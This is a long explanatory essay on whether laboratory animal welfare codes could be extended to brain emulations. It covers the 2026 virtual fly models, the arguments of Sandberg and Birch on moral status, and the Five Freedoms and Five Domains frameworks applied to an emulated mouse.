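# Adapting Animal Welfare Codes to Brain Emulations

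## What a brain emulation is and what a welfare code does

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the causal workings of a particular animal's or person's brain. A welfare code is a set of rules or guidelines for keeping and treating animals. Existing codes cover living animals, mostly on farms and in laboratories. Nobody has yet emulated a mouse brain, let alone a human one, but several groups are working towards it, and one reason they give is that researchers could run experiments on the model. If an emulated mouse were sentient, meaning that it had experiences that felt good or bad to it, those experiments would raise the same questions as experiments on living mice. Lawmakers have been writing rules for laboratory animals since the nineteenth century, so it is natural to ask whether those rules could also apply to people who run emulations.

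### Emulation and simulation

Researchers often use "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably, but *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them. It defines a simulation as a model that matches the original's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but doesn't necessarily reproduce what caused them. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail.

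Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either find the memory or report that there was none. Many different brains could have produced the same diary, so it doesn't contain enough information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

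The "digital twin" planned by Stanford University's Digital Brain Project would be a simulation, like the diary model. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on the recordings. Much of the data will come from functional MRI, which measures blood flow and cannot pick out single neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues consider functional MRI too coarse for emulation.

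The "chosen level of detail" matters because a model might reproduce how every neuron in a brain triggers its neighbours but leave out the molecules inside each one, and nobody knows whether that would be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues list electrical junctions between cells, non-neuronal cells and neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons respond) among the features whose importance is poorly understood. They grade models on seven scales, including the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons covered and how far connections can change with experience. They also set a minimum that a model must reach to count as an emulation. Reaching it only makes a model a candidate, and how closely the model matches a living brain is measured separately.

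### How an emulation is made

To build a brain emulation, researchers first record a living animal's neurons with electrodes, or with microscopes that detect fluorescent markers of activity. They may also switch particular neurons on or off to see the effect. The recordings supply the firing rates and timing that the finished model has to match. In mice, the best methods record about a million neurons at once, roughly 1% of the brain, and most of these methods are too slow to detect individual spikes. No team has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at single-neuron resolution.

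The next step, mapping the wiring, destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The resulting map, called a connectome, shows which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. The connectome of the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which a large consortium published in September 2026, contains 166,700 neurons. *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, 2026) reports that it took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. The largest dense reconstruction from a mouse that Zanichelli and colleagues list is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. They estimate that the data for a whole mouse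 brain would take up around an exabyte, or a billion gigabytes.

Once modellers have both kinds of data, they turn the map into a simulation they can run. The simplest commonly used unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires when it crosses a threshold. More detailed models simulate the flow of ions through each branch of the cell. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain with simplified neurons needs one or two terabytes of memory. A single current graphics processor can do the arithmetic fast enough but has well under a third of that memory.

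The last stage gives the model a body and an environment. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of such work, describes two feedback loops. A body in a physics simulator returns the effects of movement to the neural model, and an environment rich in things to see, smell or touch adds further feedback. The review lists as an advantage that experimenters can perturb both the brain model and the body without restriction, whereas welfare codes exist largely to restrict what experimenters may do to living animals.

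### Where the work stands

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then eats. Millions of people saw posts describing it as an uploaded fly. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes something more limited. The brain model has about 140,000 integrate-and-fire neurons and some 50 million connections, which come from an earlier map of a fly's brain. Every 15 milliseconds the program passes signals between brain and body. Virtual sugar on a leg makes taste neurons fire, and virtual dust makes touch neurons in the antennae fire. The program then reads a few of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and uses them to steer controllers that engineers had already trained to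 move like a fly. The model's visual neurons are active too, but Eon calls that activity somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

The controllers are the weak point. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, by the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, objects that a body already programmed to balance, walk and groom would make even random signals look like fly behaviour. Another group soon gave that objection some support by using a neural network based on a nematode worm's wiring to control a virtual fly's body, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes. An inspector therefore could not tell from the behaviour on screen alone whether an emulation was producing it. Carboncopies would test an emulation by comparing its internal activity with that of a living fly, both during a task and at rest.

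The September map made more ambitious attempts possible because it includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to the spinal cord, and so traces the wiring from the senses to the neurons that control the leg muscles. Within four days of Google's announcement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, software engineers were showing the map being trained to play the video games Doom and Super Mario 64. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations with public code and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of one, a fly playing a rhythm game, said that it was overtrained on a single track and failed on others. In some projects, a flexible program trained on top of the map, rather than the map itself, produced the behavior.

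The map's omissions explain much of this. It records how many synapses join two neurons but, as Mineault points out, not the strength or signal delay of each synapse or the electrical properties of each cell. The brain model that Eon used therefore gives every neuron the same properties and multiplies every synapse count by one constant, which its makers found by trial and error. The model also largely lacks hunger, hormones, learning and most other things that change how a fly responds from one hour to the next.

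*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026), a more careful study from this autumn, shows how much these gaps matter. It simulated a female fly's whole nervous system without any fitting. The neuron that triggers the escape jump failed to pass on its signal, because in a real fly much of that signal crosses electrical junctions that the map does not show. The researchers had to add a connection by hand. Smells activated 68% of the cells in the model's main memory centre, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly. After the researchers turned down one class of synapse and added a rule by which dopamine weakens certain connections, the model learned to avoid an odour it had previously approached. At least one fly model can therefore learn, though only through one rule acting at one site.

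The same model, in a virtual body, reached 95% of the odour sources in its arenas, while a version with scrambled wiring reached 18%. Despite this gap, Muñoz Arias (2026), who rebuilt the set-up in *The cyborg fly*, concluded that a hand-written rule steered the fly, using a single number from the network. Muñoz Arias also ran both the male and the female nervous system in bodies without that help. These models stuck out the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, in response to sugar, and their legs resisted a push, but they could not hold the body upright or coordinate the six legs. In late 2026, then, a fly's wiring gives a computer model some real reflexes and command signals, but the model is still far from reproducing a fly.

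Emulations of mammal brains are further off still. The closest to a mouse brain emulation is the model described in Allen Institute's *One of worlds most detailed virtual brain simulations*, which ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku in November 2025. It has almost ten million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses, but it covers only the cortex, in a resting state. Its makers built it from databases of cell types and connections, so it isn't a copy of any individual mouse's brain. Eon wants to emulate a whole mouse brain, about 70 million neurons, within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. That date looks very optimistic given what the fly models cannot yet do.

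### What a welfare code does

During the September demonstrations, a Reddit user worried that people were torturing the virtual fly. Mineault answered that these models are not conscious. There was nobody the user could have complained to, and the same would usually have been true for a living fly.

Every code has to specify whom it covers. The European Union's 2010 directive on animals in science covers live vertebrates and cephalopods (such as octopuses and squid). The United States' Animal Welfare Act excludes mice, rats and birds bred for research, which make up most of the country's laboratory animals. Neither law would cover an emulated mouse, because neither treats a computer model as an animal.

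A code then states what keepers must do. Some requirements are physical and easy to measure. For example, the European directive requires a cage for laboratory mice to have at least 330 square centimetres of floor, about half a sheet of A4 paper. Other requirements are procedural, such as the duty to get a project approved before it starts. A committee inside the institution, a government inspector or a private certifier may check compliance, and they differ a good deal in how much they can see and how independent they are. Responses to a breach can range from a letter of advice to a suspended licence, a fine or a prosecution.

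Ethical guidance, voluntary certification and binding law differ in the consequences of a breach. Guidance describes good practice and relies on keepers to follow it willingly. The Five Freedoms, a British list formalised in 1979 of what kept animals should be free from or free to do, are guidance unless a certification scheme or law adopts them. Under voluntary certification, a keeper applies to be inspected and can lose the certificate for a breach. Keepers who dislike the standard can stay out of certification, but the law applies to them whether they agree or not.

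One text can serve more than one of these functions. The *Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals*, an American handbook, is guidance for anyone who uses it. The private body AAALAC International also uses it as a standard for accrediting laboratories that apply, and the US Public Health Service makes following it a condition of research funding. A mouse in a privately funded American laboratory may therefore have no federal protection, while a mouse of the same strain at a university with Public Health Service funding has substantial protection. Standards for emulations could likewise start as guidance and become requirements, but only if a funder or legislature attached consequences to them.

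### Three views of welfare and an emulated mouse

Codes also differ in what they are meant to protect. In the 1990s the animal scientist David Fraser and colleagues distinguished three views of welfare. The first is based on feelings, so an animal fares well if it is mostly free of pain and fear and has some pleasure. The second is based on biological functioning, which means health, growth and normal reproduction. The third is based on natural living, which means that an animal should be able to behave as its kind evolved to behave. A mouse in a clean, bare cage can do well by the standard of functioning, because it can put on weight, stay free of disease and raise large litters. It does badly by the standard of natural living, because it cannot burrow and has no material to build a nest. How it feels is harder to establish, and researchers look for clues in what mice choose and how they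 behave.

Suppose a laboratory records the brain of an adult female mouse, kills her, maps the brain, and builds an emulation that meets the minimum Zanichelli and colleagues propose. The emulation runs in a virtual body inside a virtual cage. European law would have covered the mouse until her death, but it does not cover the emulation. The functioning view is the hardest to carry over. A virtual body need not grow, catch an infection or have young unless somebody programs it to, so "healthy" would need a new meaning, perhaps that the neural activity stays within the range of a living mouse. Natural living carries over more easily, because the emulated brain would presumably have the original's urge to burrow, even if the cage contained nothing to dig in. The feelings view depends on whether the emulation is sentient.

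The person running the emulation could also pause the mouse, copy it, run it at ten times normal speed or restore it to how it was yesterday, which no animal keeper has been able to do. Even ordinary care would become a set of software choices. A programmer would decide whether the cage has 330 square centimetres of floor, and the mouse would have company only if the laboratory emulated a second mouse or wrote a simulation that could pass for one.

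## Should an emulated animal be treated as the living animal would be?

The law that protects a living mouse does not extend to her emulation. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, the Oxford philosopher Anders Sandberg (2014) argued for closing that gap, at least morally. He accepts that the moral status of emulated animals is uncertain, and he proposes judging their treatment by analogy with the living animal. His principle of assuming the most, as quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, is that we should assume an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it correspondingly.

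### Sandberg's argument

Sandberg argues that researchers should treat the emulation as they would have to treat the living mouse. The living mouse has interests, above all an interest in not suffering. Her emulation reproduces the causes of her behaviour as well as the behaviour itself, and nobody can rule out that reproducing those causes also reproduces her experiences.

Sandberg's best-known example is a pinched tail. In remarks carried by MacSurfer, he imagines reaching into a cage and pinching a laboratory rat, which squeals and runs away. Such treatment is subject to strict animal research regulations. He then imagines putting on virtual reality gloves and doing the same to a simulated animal. A cartoon rat might squeal too, but only because a programmer had linked the pinch to a sound. In an emulation, the pinch would activate the modelled touch and pain neurons, and their signals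 would spread along the same pathways as in the living animal and produce the squeal. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015) reports that Sandberg concluded in a talk at Oxford that an experiment too painful to do on a living animal may be too painful to do on its emulation.

### Testing the premises

Few people deny that a mouse has interests. Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, contrasts kicking over a pile of pebbles, which can wrong only the person who stacked it, with kicking a dog, which harms the dog even if its owner doesn't mind. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, says he has met very few people who can sustain a doubt that all mammals are sentient. He classes all adult vertebrates as "sentience candidates", which roughly means that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore the realistic possibility that they are sentient. He also includes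 adult insects but not nematode worms, though he thinks the worms deserve further investigation. The argument therefore starts from a better-supported premise for an emulated mouse than for an emulated fly, and from a weaker one still for an emulated worm.

An emulation, by definition, reproduces the causes of the original's behaviour, but someone has to establish that a particular model is an emulation. In a passage quoted in *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022), Sandberg concedes that brain emulation depends on facts nobody can predict. One is scale separation, which means that a model can omit detail below some level, such as the whole neuron, without losing anything that matters at higher levels.

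The worm *C. elegans* shows how that assumption can fail. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since the 1980s. OpenWorm, a project that began in 2011, set out to emulate them one by one, and in 2014 its software drove a Lego robot that stopped when something stimulated its "nose". Birch expected a full emulation to follow, but none has. Money was short, and the map didn't show how strong the connections were. A deeper problem is that a model that treats each neuron as one unit leaves out what happens inside it. The worm steers towards a smell with the help of a single neuron, in which one part of the fibre tracks the side-to-side swing of the head and another tracks the strength of the odour, and the neuron combines the two.

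*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, a paper in the philosophy of AI, supports a more general objection. It argues that a simulation shares only a mathematical structure with the brain, while a duplicate shares its relevant physical properties and causal processes. An ordinary computer stores a neuron's voltage as a number in memory, with no difference in charge across a membrane, so even a very detailed emulation on one would be a simulation in the paper's sense. A defender of Sandberg can answer that the numbers also have effects. When one modelled neuron crosses its threshold, that event in the machine changes the state of the next. The causal pattern is the same, though the material differs, so the dispute becomes whether the pattern is enough for experience.

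Functionalists think an emulated brain can be conscious, because they hold that a mental state depends on what it does in a system, not on what the system is made of. Chomanski quotes an argument by Tyler Bancroft that supports a similar view. Bancroft argues that consciousness is a product of the brain, which processes information through the activity of cells that obey the laws of physics. Since mathematics can represent physical systems to any precision and computers can solve the equations, computers can simulate a brain's activity to any precision. Bancroft concludes that we must consider the possibility that such simulations are conscious. This last step is weak, because a precise simulation need not reproduce the properties of what it simulates, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. But Bancroft claims only that the simulations might be conscious, and Sandberg's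 argument requires no more than that.

Chomanski also reports an objection from Eric Mandelbaum. Neurons constantly convert information between electrical and chemical forms. If consciousness arises from that exchange and from the particular hardware that carries it out, copying which neuron excites which would not be enough to produce it. Perhaps an emulation has to model events inside and between neurons much more finely than its makers now plan. Better emulations could then still be sentient, but a model would have to meet a higher standard before a welfare code covered it. Or perhaps the chemistry has to be real, in which case no program on an ordinary computer could be sentient, however detailed it was, and a welfare code for such programs would have nothing to protect.

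Expert opinion leans towards the functionalists, but not heavily enough to settle the matter. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, how likely it was that various kinds of computer system could in principle have experiences. Brain simulations received the highest median estimate, 88%, compared with 70% for machine-learning systems such as language models. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that their survey probably over-represents people who take the idea seriously. They also told participants to consider only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare, so the 88% is not an estimate for an emulated mouse. Among philosophers of mind more broadly, a 2020 survey they cite found that about 36% accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness, making it the most popular view.

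No obvious experiment would decide the question. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg suggests that the first useful evidence may come from a human emulation, because researchers could ask it whether it was conscious and in pain. But its answer would be hard to interpret, because an emulation that reproduced the causes of human speech would presumably say yes whether or not it felt anything. A mouse can't be asked at all, and Chomanski thinks consciousness may be even harder to establish in animal emulations than in human ones.

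### Acting without an answer

Supporters of precaution reply that the doubt is a reason for care. Bostrom imagines two pest exterminators who have sealed a building and are about to release the gas when one hears what sounds like knocking. The other asks whether it could have been the wind and, when the first isn't certain, says they should start fumigating. Most readers will agree with Bostrom that this is reckless. The chance that somebody is inside is reason enough to check, since the gas would kill them and checking would take only a few minutes.

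Emulation differs from the sealed building in an important way, because people are often inside buildings and the exterminators could open the door and look, whereas nobody has ever confirmed that any software is sentient. Bostrom argues for steps that are "easy and inexpensive", and some of Sandberg's suggestions fit that description, such as giving an emulated mouse virtual painkillers. Refusing to run a valuable experiment because it would be too painful for a living mouse is a much larger sacrifice, and the story of the exterminators gives less support for it.

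One alternative is to discount harm to an emulation according to how likely it is to be sentient. A researcher who gave an emulated mouse a one-in-five chance of being sentient could count harm to five emulations as equal to harm to one living mouse. Sandberg's rule has no such discount, which is probably an advantage in a welfare code. Nobody knows how to estimate the chance of sentience, and a laboratory with an interest in the result would be tempted to choose a low number. Existing codes don't discount for uncertainty either. The European directive requires approval for painful experiments on both octopuses and mice, though scientists are surer that mice are sentient. Discounting might also change less than it seems to, because a laboratory that can emulate one mouse can easily run a thousand copies.

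Birch reaches a similar position more cautiously. He grants that sentience could depend on processes at very small scales, below those a model needs to recreate behaviour, and says that "we should not run that risk". Under his framework, possible sentience creates a duty to consider which precautions are proportionate, rather than automatically requiring equal treatment, and he would put the question of proportionality to bodies such as citizens' assemblies. Sandberg makes the treatment of the living animal the default, whereas Birch considers it one option for society to debate, although he says that research on emulated animals should be regulated similarly to research on living ones.

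### Cruelty and character

Another argument for treating emulations well doesn't depend on whether they feel anything. Immanuel Kant held that animals have no moral claims of their own, but that people who are cruel to them become harder towards other people. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* quotes Sandberg's summary of such theories, in which our duties towards animals are "indirect duties towards humanity". His sentence about the mouse's tail fits this view better than it fits his own principle. If pinching a living mouse is cruel, he writes, "the same cruel impulse is present" when someone pinches the emulated one. This claim is about the person doing the pinching, so it would hold even if the emulated mouse felt nothing.

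One argument for protecting emulated animals is that people who mistreat them will go on to treat animals or other people worse. That is an empirical claim and would need testing. The argument also applies to a player who torments a cartoon mouse in a game, since the player may have the same cruel impulse even though no brain is being emulated. But a scientist who pinches an emulated mouse's tail to study pain may have no cruel impulse, and a program that runs ten thousand pinches overnight, unwatched, has no character to corrupt. The argument could therefore support rules for public demonstrations and games, but it gives little protection in laboratories, where most emulated animals would presumably be.

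### The fly models of 2026

The virtual flies of 2026 are the closest thing to a test case. If Birch is right about adult insects, a living fly has interests that deserve some weight. But in Eon's fly and most of the September demonstrations, the wiring contributed too little to the behaviour to support the claim that the models reproduce the causes of a fly's behaviour. Sandberg's principle applies to emulations, so it does not yet cover these models.

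That is the best case for Mineault's flat statement that virtual fly brains are not conscious. He offers no theory of consciousness to support it, but he explains in detail how much the models lack. This is stronger evidence that nobody has emulated a fly than that the software feels nothing. Still, the reason to suspect that a virtual fly has experiences was its likeness to a real one. Without that likeness, there is little more reason to worry about these programs than about other neural networks of similar size.

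In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, the technology blogger Webb (2026) agrees that the fly's wiring map is unlikely to be sentient, but he is uneasy because it comes from a living animal and has a small chance of being an ancestor of software that does feel. Either way, he worries that people who show no respect for a model made from a fly may go on to show none for one made from a cat or a human baby. He doesn't want the experiments to stop, and points out that scientists have bred and etherised millions of real flies. He asks people to treat such models with respect and to practise doing so.

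The map's origin and the worry about later software are weak reasons to protect the present models. The map has the same origin whether someone runs it or leaves it on a disk, so its origin gives no reason to treat a model that might suffer differently from a file that certainly doesn't. The worry about later software is more persuasive, and Birch bases a policy principle on a similar idea. Under his run-ahead principle, regulation of sentient AI should always be somewhat stricter than current technology warrants, because a breakthrough could arrive before lawmakers have time to respond.

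### Equal treatment under unequal laws

If a fly were completely emulated and given exactly the legal standing of a living fly, it would gain almost no protection in most laboratories. The European directive leaves out insects, and so does British licensing, as Bostrom describes it. A researcher in either place can pull the legs off a fruit fly without committee approval. An emulated mouse would be well protected in Europe, but in the United States the Animal Welfare Act would exclude it, as it does living mice. Chomanski raises this possibility about emulated animals in general, and adds that some scholars consider the act poorly enforced even for the species it covers.

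Birch makes the same criticism of a proposal by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who would give any AI system that might be conscious the legal protection that other sentient beings have. He replies that where laboratory rats have no protection, somebody will argue that an AI system can have no stronger claim than a rat. He wants "levelling up" instead, in which laws are strong enough to prevent needless suffering and apply the same rules to living and artificial candidates for sentience.

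Sandberg's principle is about moral treatment, so it doesn't require anyone to copy these gaps. But the easiest way to write it into law, adding "or an emulation of one" to the existing definition of a protected animal, would copy them all. A better code for emulations would have its own list of species, based on the evidence for sentience. At first, a laboratory might need approval to run one emulated fly but be able to kill a thousand living ones without any paperwork. That inconsistency would be an argument for extending the rules to living flies, though a legislature could just as easily take it as a reason to drop the emulated ones.

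### How faithful an emulation must be

Few people think that every model of neurons needs protection, so a welfare code needs a threshold of complexity above which emulations are protected. Sandberg, who used to simulate neural networks, told Live Science that one evening, as he switched off his computer, he wondered whether he was killing something. He decided that his network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria under his shoes, but that a sufficiently complex one might be worth caring about.

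Birch gives the most definite answer so far. He would treat a complete, neuron-by-neuron emulation of an insect, fish or mouse as a sentience candidate if it moved around a virtual or real environment and showed the same pattern of behaviour that made the living animal a candidate. Elsewhere he says such behaviour might include tending wounds, learning to avoid a place where something hurt the animal (conditioned place avoidance), and making trade-offs, such as putting up with a mild shock to reach good food but not poor food.

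The requirement of a neuron-by-neuron copy matters as much as the behaviour. Birch warns of a "gaming problem", in which a system shows apparent signs of sentience because its designers or training data led it to, and he would discount any sign that might have arisen that way. His main examples are language models, but the warning also applies to virtual flies, because their trained controllers can produce a lifelike walk on their own. Even the odour avoidance in Minnick and colleagues' model depended on a rule they had added, so it is poor evidence that the odour had become unpleasant to the emulated animal.

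A purely structural threshold, such as a minimum share of neurons, would be easier to check, but it would mean different things in different species. Mineault notes that much of what a fly's brain does depends on its wiring, while the mammalian cortex relies a good deal on learning. A model with all of a mouse's neurons but no learned connection strengths would therefore be less complete than the equivalent model of a fly. Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing brain simulations from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. None scored highly on all of them, and some dimensions were absent from every model. A code that required high scores on every dimension would cover nothing at present, and that might not change for a long time.

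Setting a high bar has a more serious drawback, because a bad copy might suffer more than a good one. *Does whole brain emulation entail…* points out that flaws introduced while building an emulation could amount to mental disorders. In 2003 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, quoted in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, compared the first conscious machines to infants that scientists had deliberately engineered to have cognitive and emotional deficits. The machines would experience their deficits, he wrote, and would have no representatives on any ethics committee. Some researchers want to create flaws deliberately. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) notes that they are exploring large brain simulations as tools for studying pathologies, often seemingly without ethical reflection. An emulated mouse with a severe seizure disorder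 might fail a test based on healthy behaviour while being worse off than any mouse that passed it.

Sandberg's principle doesn't work well in this case either, because it is based on what the original animal could feel, and a damaged emulation could have states that the original never had. He says that if early scans produce brain-damaged emulations, we would have a duty to take care of them, but that duty needs a basis other than the analogy with a healthy animal.

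A partial remedy is to look for the parts of the brain that seem to matter most. Birch proposes that a neural organoid, a small piece of brain tissue grown in a dish, becomes a sentience candidate if it has a working brainstem, or an artificial equivalent, that regulates arousal and produces cycles of sleep and waking. He doesn't apply this rule to software. If someone did, it would exclude the simulated mouse cortex that ran on the Fugaku supercomputer but might include a much smaller model that had a brainstem.

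Birch's framework also has a category below sentience candidates, the "investigation priority", for systems that fall short on present evidence but might qualify after further study. That suggests a code with two levels. Complete emulations that behave like the original would get the protection due to a living animal. Partial, damaged or bodiless models would not, but the people running them would have to look for signs of suffering and stop if they found any. The code could also apply to a project before its model qualified. In discussing the possible scope of a moratorium, Birch includes any research that emulates the nervous system of a sentience candidate neuron by neuron. That would already cover a serious attempt to emulate a fly, and he admits that it would also cover some very simple systems.

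The lower level would matter most where there is no behaviour to observe. An emulated mouse that licked her pinched tail, and afterwards avoided the corner where it happened, would meet Birch's test. If the laboratory ran the same brain without a body and sent the signal of a pinch directly to its sensory neurons, she could do neither, even if she felt pain. A laboratory that wanted to avoid the code could easily do so by removing the body.

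## The Five Freedoms and Five Domains applied to an emulated mouse

A rule that laboratories must treat an emulated mouse like a living one works only if there are written standards for treating living mice. The Five Freedoms and the Five Domains have shaped many modern welfare codes. Assessors use the Five Domains to infer how an animal feels from its nutrition, environment, health and behavioural interactions. Both lists were written for animals with living bodies, and some of their items make little sense for a mouse whose body and cage are software.

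### From the Brambell report to the Five Freedoms

In 1964 Ruth Harrison published *Animal Machines*, a book about the new intensive farms. According to *What We Know about the Public's Level of Concern*, the book prompted the British government to commission an inquiry under Professor Roger Brambell. In its 1965 report, his committee said every farm animal should be free to get up, lie down, turn round, groom and stretch its limbs. These modest demands all concern the room an animal has to move, and none covers food, illness or fear.

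The Farm Animal Welfare Council, a government advisory body, produced a broader list in 1979. RSPCA Australia's *What are the Five Freedoms of animal welfare?* credits the initiative to Professor John Webster. Each freedom has a provision, which describes what the keeper should supply. In the wording that later became standard, they are roughly as follows:

| Freedom | Provision |
|---|---|
| From hunger and thirst | Ready access to fresh water and a diet that maintains full health and vigour |
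| From discomfort | A suitable environment, including shelter and a comfortable resting area |
| From pain, injury and disease | Prevention, or rapid diagnosis and treatment |
| To express normal behaviour | Enough space, proper facilities and company of the animal's own kind |
| From fear and distress | Conditions and treatment that avoid mental suffering |

The provisions made the list practical because they were things a farmer could supply, such as water to prevent thirst. *A Critique of FAWC's Five Freedoms* (McCulloch, 2012) reports that the freedoms came to underlie much animal welfare legislation, along with farming codes, accreditation schemes and the teaching of veterinary students.

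### Objections to the freedoms

McCulloch concluded that each of the five freedoms is necessary for analysing an animal's welfare and that the five together are sufficient. He notes that an unnecessary freedom would do harm, because regulations based on it could cost farmers money without improving welfare. Laboratories that run emulations could face the same needless expense, so legislators should apply a freedom to an emulated mouse only if it still protects the mouse from something.

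His main criticism is that the freedoms are ideals. No farm keeps its animals wholly free from discomfort, and the list gives no way to decide how much discomfort is acceptable. Somebody has to decide that separately, as European lawmakers did when they set the floor area of a mouse cage at 330 square centimetres.

David Mellor, a New Zealand animal welfare scientist, writes in *Updating Animal Welfare Thinking* (2016) that "free" in the Five Freedoms originally meant "as free as possible from", but that some animal advocates and other groups came to present the freedoms as absolute, or even as rights. In *Moving beyond the “Five Freedoms” by Updating the “Five Provisions”* (2016), he lists this misunderstanding as one of two key disadvantages of the freedoms.

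No keeper could free an animal completely from unpleasant feelings, because some of them keep it alive. Mellor, Beausoleil and colleagues (2020), in *The 2020 Five Domains Model*, call these feelings "survival-critical" and include breathlessness, thirst, hunger, nausea and about 30 varieties of pain. Hunger, for example, starts when receptors detect an imbalance in the body, and the brain turns their signals into an unpleasant feeling that drives the animal to look for food. The hungrier the animal is, the stronger the drive, and the feeling fades once it has eaten. A keeper can make hunger mild and brief but can't abolish it without also removing much of the animal's reason to eat. McCulloch adds in a note that an animal completely free from hunger would starve. Loneliness, boredom, fear and frustration come mainly from an animal's surroundings, so a keeper can do more to prevent them.

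The other common complaint is that four of the five are freedoms *from* something. An animal could be free of hunger, pain and fear and still have little to enjoy. The Farm Animal Welfare Council itself later criticised the list for this. McCulloch disagrees, arguing that an animal with all five freedoms should have good welfare from its own point of view. Webster (2016), in *Animal Welfare*, also defends the freedoms as a way to check whether a keeper's actions have worked. He regards the Five Domains as a complementary tool with a different aim. Littlewood, Beausoleil and Mellor (2026) report in *Updating the Five Provisions* that Webster has since replaced the freedom to exhibit natural behaviour with "freedom of choice", because he thinks the old wording gave too little recognition to the quality of animals' lives.

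### The Five Domains

Mellor and Cam Reid published the Five Domains in 1994 to assess the harm that research and teaching did to animals. Until then, reviewers had usually considered only the procedure itself, such as an operation, and had largely ignored the rest of the animal's circumstances. In 1997 New Zealand required the committees that approve animal experiments to use the model. Because it was first developed for animals used in research and teaching, it should suit an emulated laboratory mouse better than the Five Freedoms, which were written for farm animals.

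The first four domains cover the animal's conditions. Nutrition includes the variety of its food as well as the amount. Physical environment covers flooring, air, temperature, noise and light, and health covers injury, disease and fitness. Behavioural interactions cover how the animal deals with its surroundings, other animals and people. The fifth domain, mental state, covers the resulting feelings. It has no measurements of its own, so an assessor infers what the animal probably feels from evidence collected under the other four. *Operational Details of the Five Domains Model* (Mellor, 2017) calls the model a "focusing device" and says it is not a definition of welfare.

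The 1994 version named only thirst, hunger, anxiety, fear and pain, and used "distress" to cover all other feelings. Mellor and colleagues explain that they kept the list short because many scientists at the time did not accept animals' feelings as a legitimate subject. Later versions named many more, and the 2015 version gave full weight to pleasant feelings, such as comfort, interest and a sense of control.

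In the 2020 version of the Five Domains, assessors also consider a handler's attitude, voice, skill and way of controlling the animal. Earlier versions mentioned people only briefly. People can worsen an animal's welfare by handling it roughly or by reminding it of something unpleasant they did before. They can also improve it, for instance by bringing food the animal likes or by calming it in a frightening place.

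Assessors grade bad and good states on separate scales. Bad states run from A (no impact) to E (very severe), according to how intense the feelings are and how long they last. Good states run from 0 to +++. Mellor and colleagues have always rejected numbers for these overall grades because numbers would imply more precision than anyone can achieve. They also require evidence from the animal itself. A sharp edge in a cage shows a risk of injury, but an assessor needs a sign such as a wound or a limp before concluding that the animal is in pain. Similarly, a running wheel doesn't count towards the grade for good states until the animal uses it.

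### How reliable the grades are

Many researchers have ignored the warning about numbers. *Rethinking the utility of the Five Domains model* (Hampton, Hemsworth and colleagues, 2023) describes how studies that score welfare usually work. A convener assembles a panel of experts or interested parties, gives them summaries of the literature and asks them to score each practice. The practices are then ranked by score. One panel scored shooting wild camels in the chest as 4D, where the number stood for suffering before death and the letter for suffering from the way the animal died.

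Hampton and colleagues consider the model useful for thinking about welfare but currently unfit for measuring it. Few of the studies they reviewed reported how the scoring panel was chosen, so bias and conflicts of interest are hard to rule out. They knew of no study that had tested whether a second panel would give the same scores. There is no agreed way to combine scores from different domains, since nobody knows how much hunger equals how much fear. Panels have often judged a procedure from documents describing how people should carry it out, without evidence of how they actually do. They write that, at worst, a score could be no more than the opinion of the panel's loudest member. They include two of their own earlier papers among those that misused the model or failed to state its limits.

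The journal that published the critique invited replies. Golledge and Nielsen (2023), in *As a mature scientific discipline animal welfare must be subject to debate*, pointed out that people use such studies to argue for policy changes, so a method less rigorous than it looks could lead them to the wrong conclusion. Three of the model's developers, Littlewood and colleagues, replied in 2026. They accept that inferring feelings and adding them up are problems, but say that these affect every method that combines several kinds of evidence, and that careful reporting can largely deal with them. They also distinguish care, which people provide, from welfare, which the animal experiences, and argue that none of the criticisms apply to using the domains to plan care, because that doesn't involve grading.

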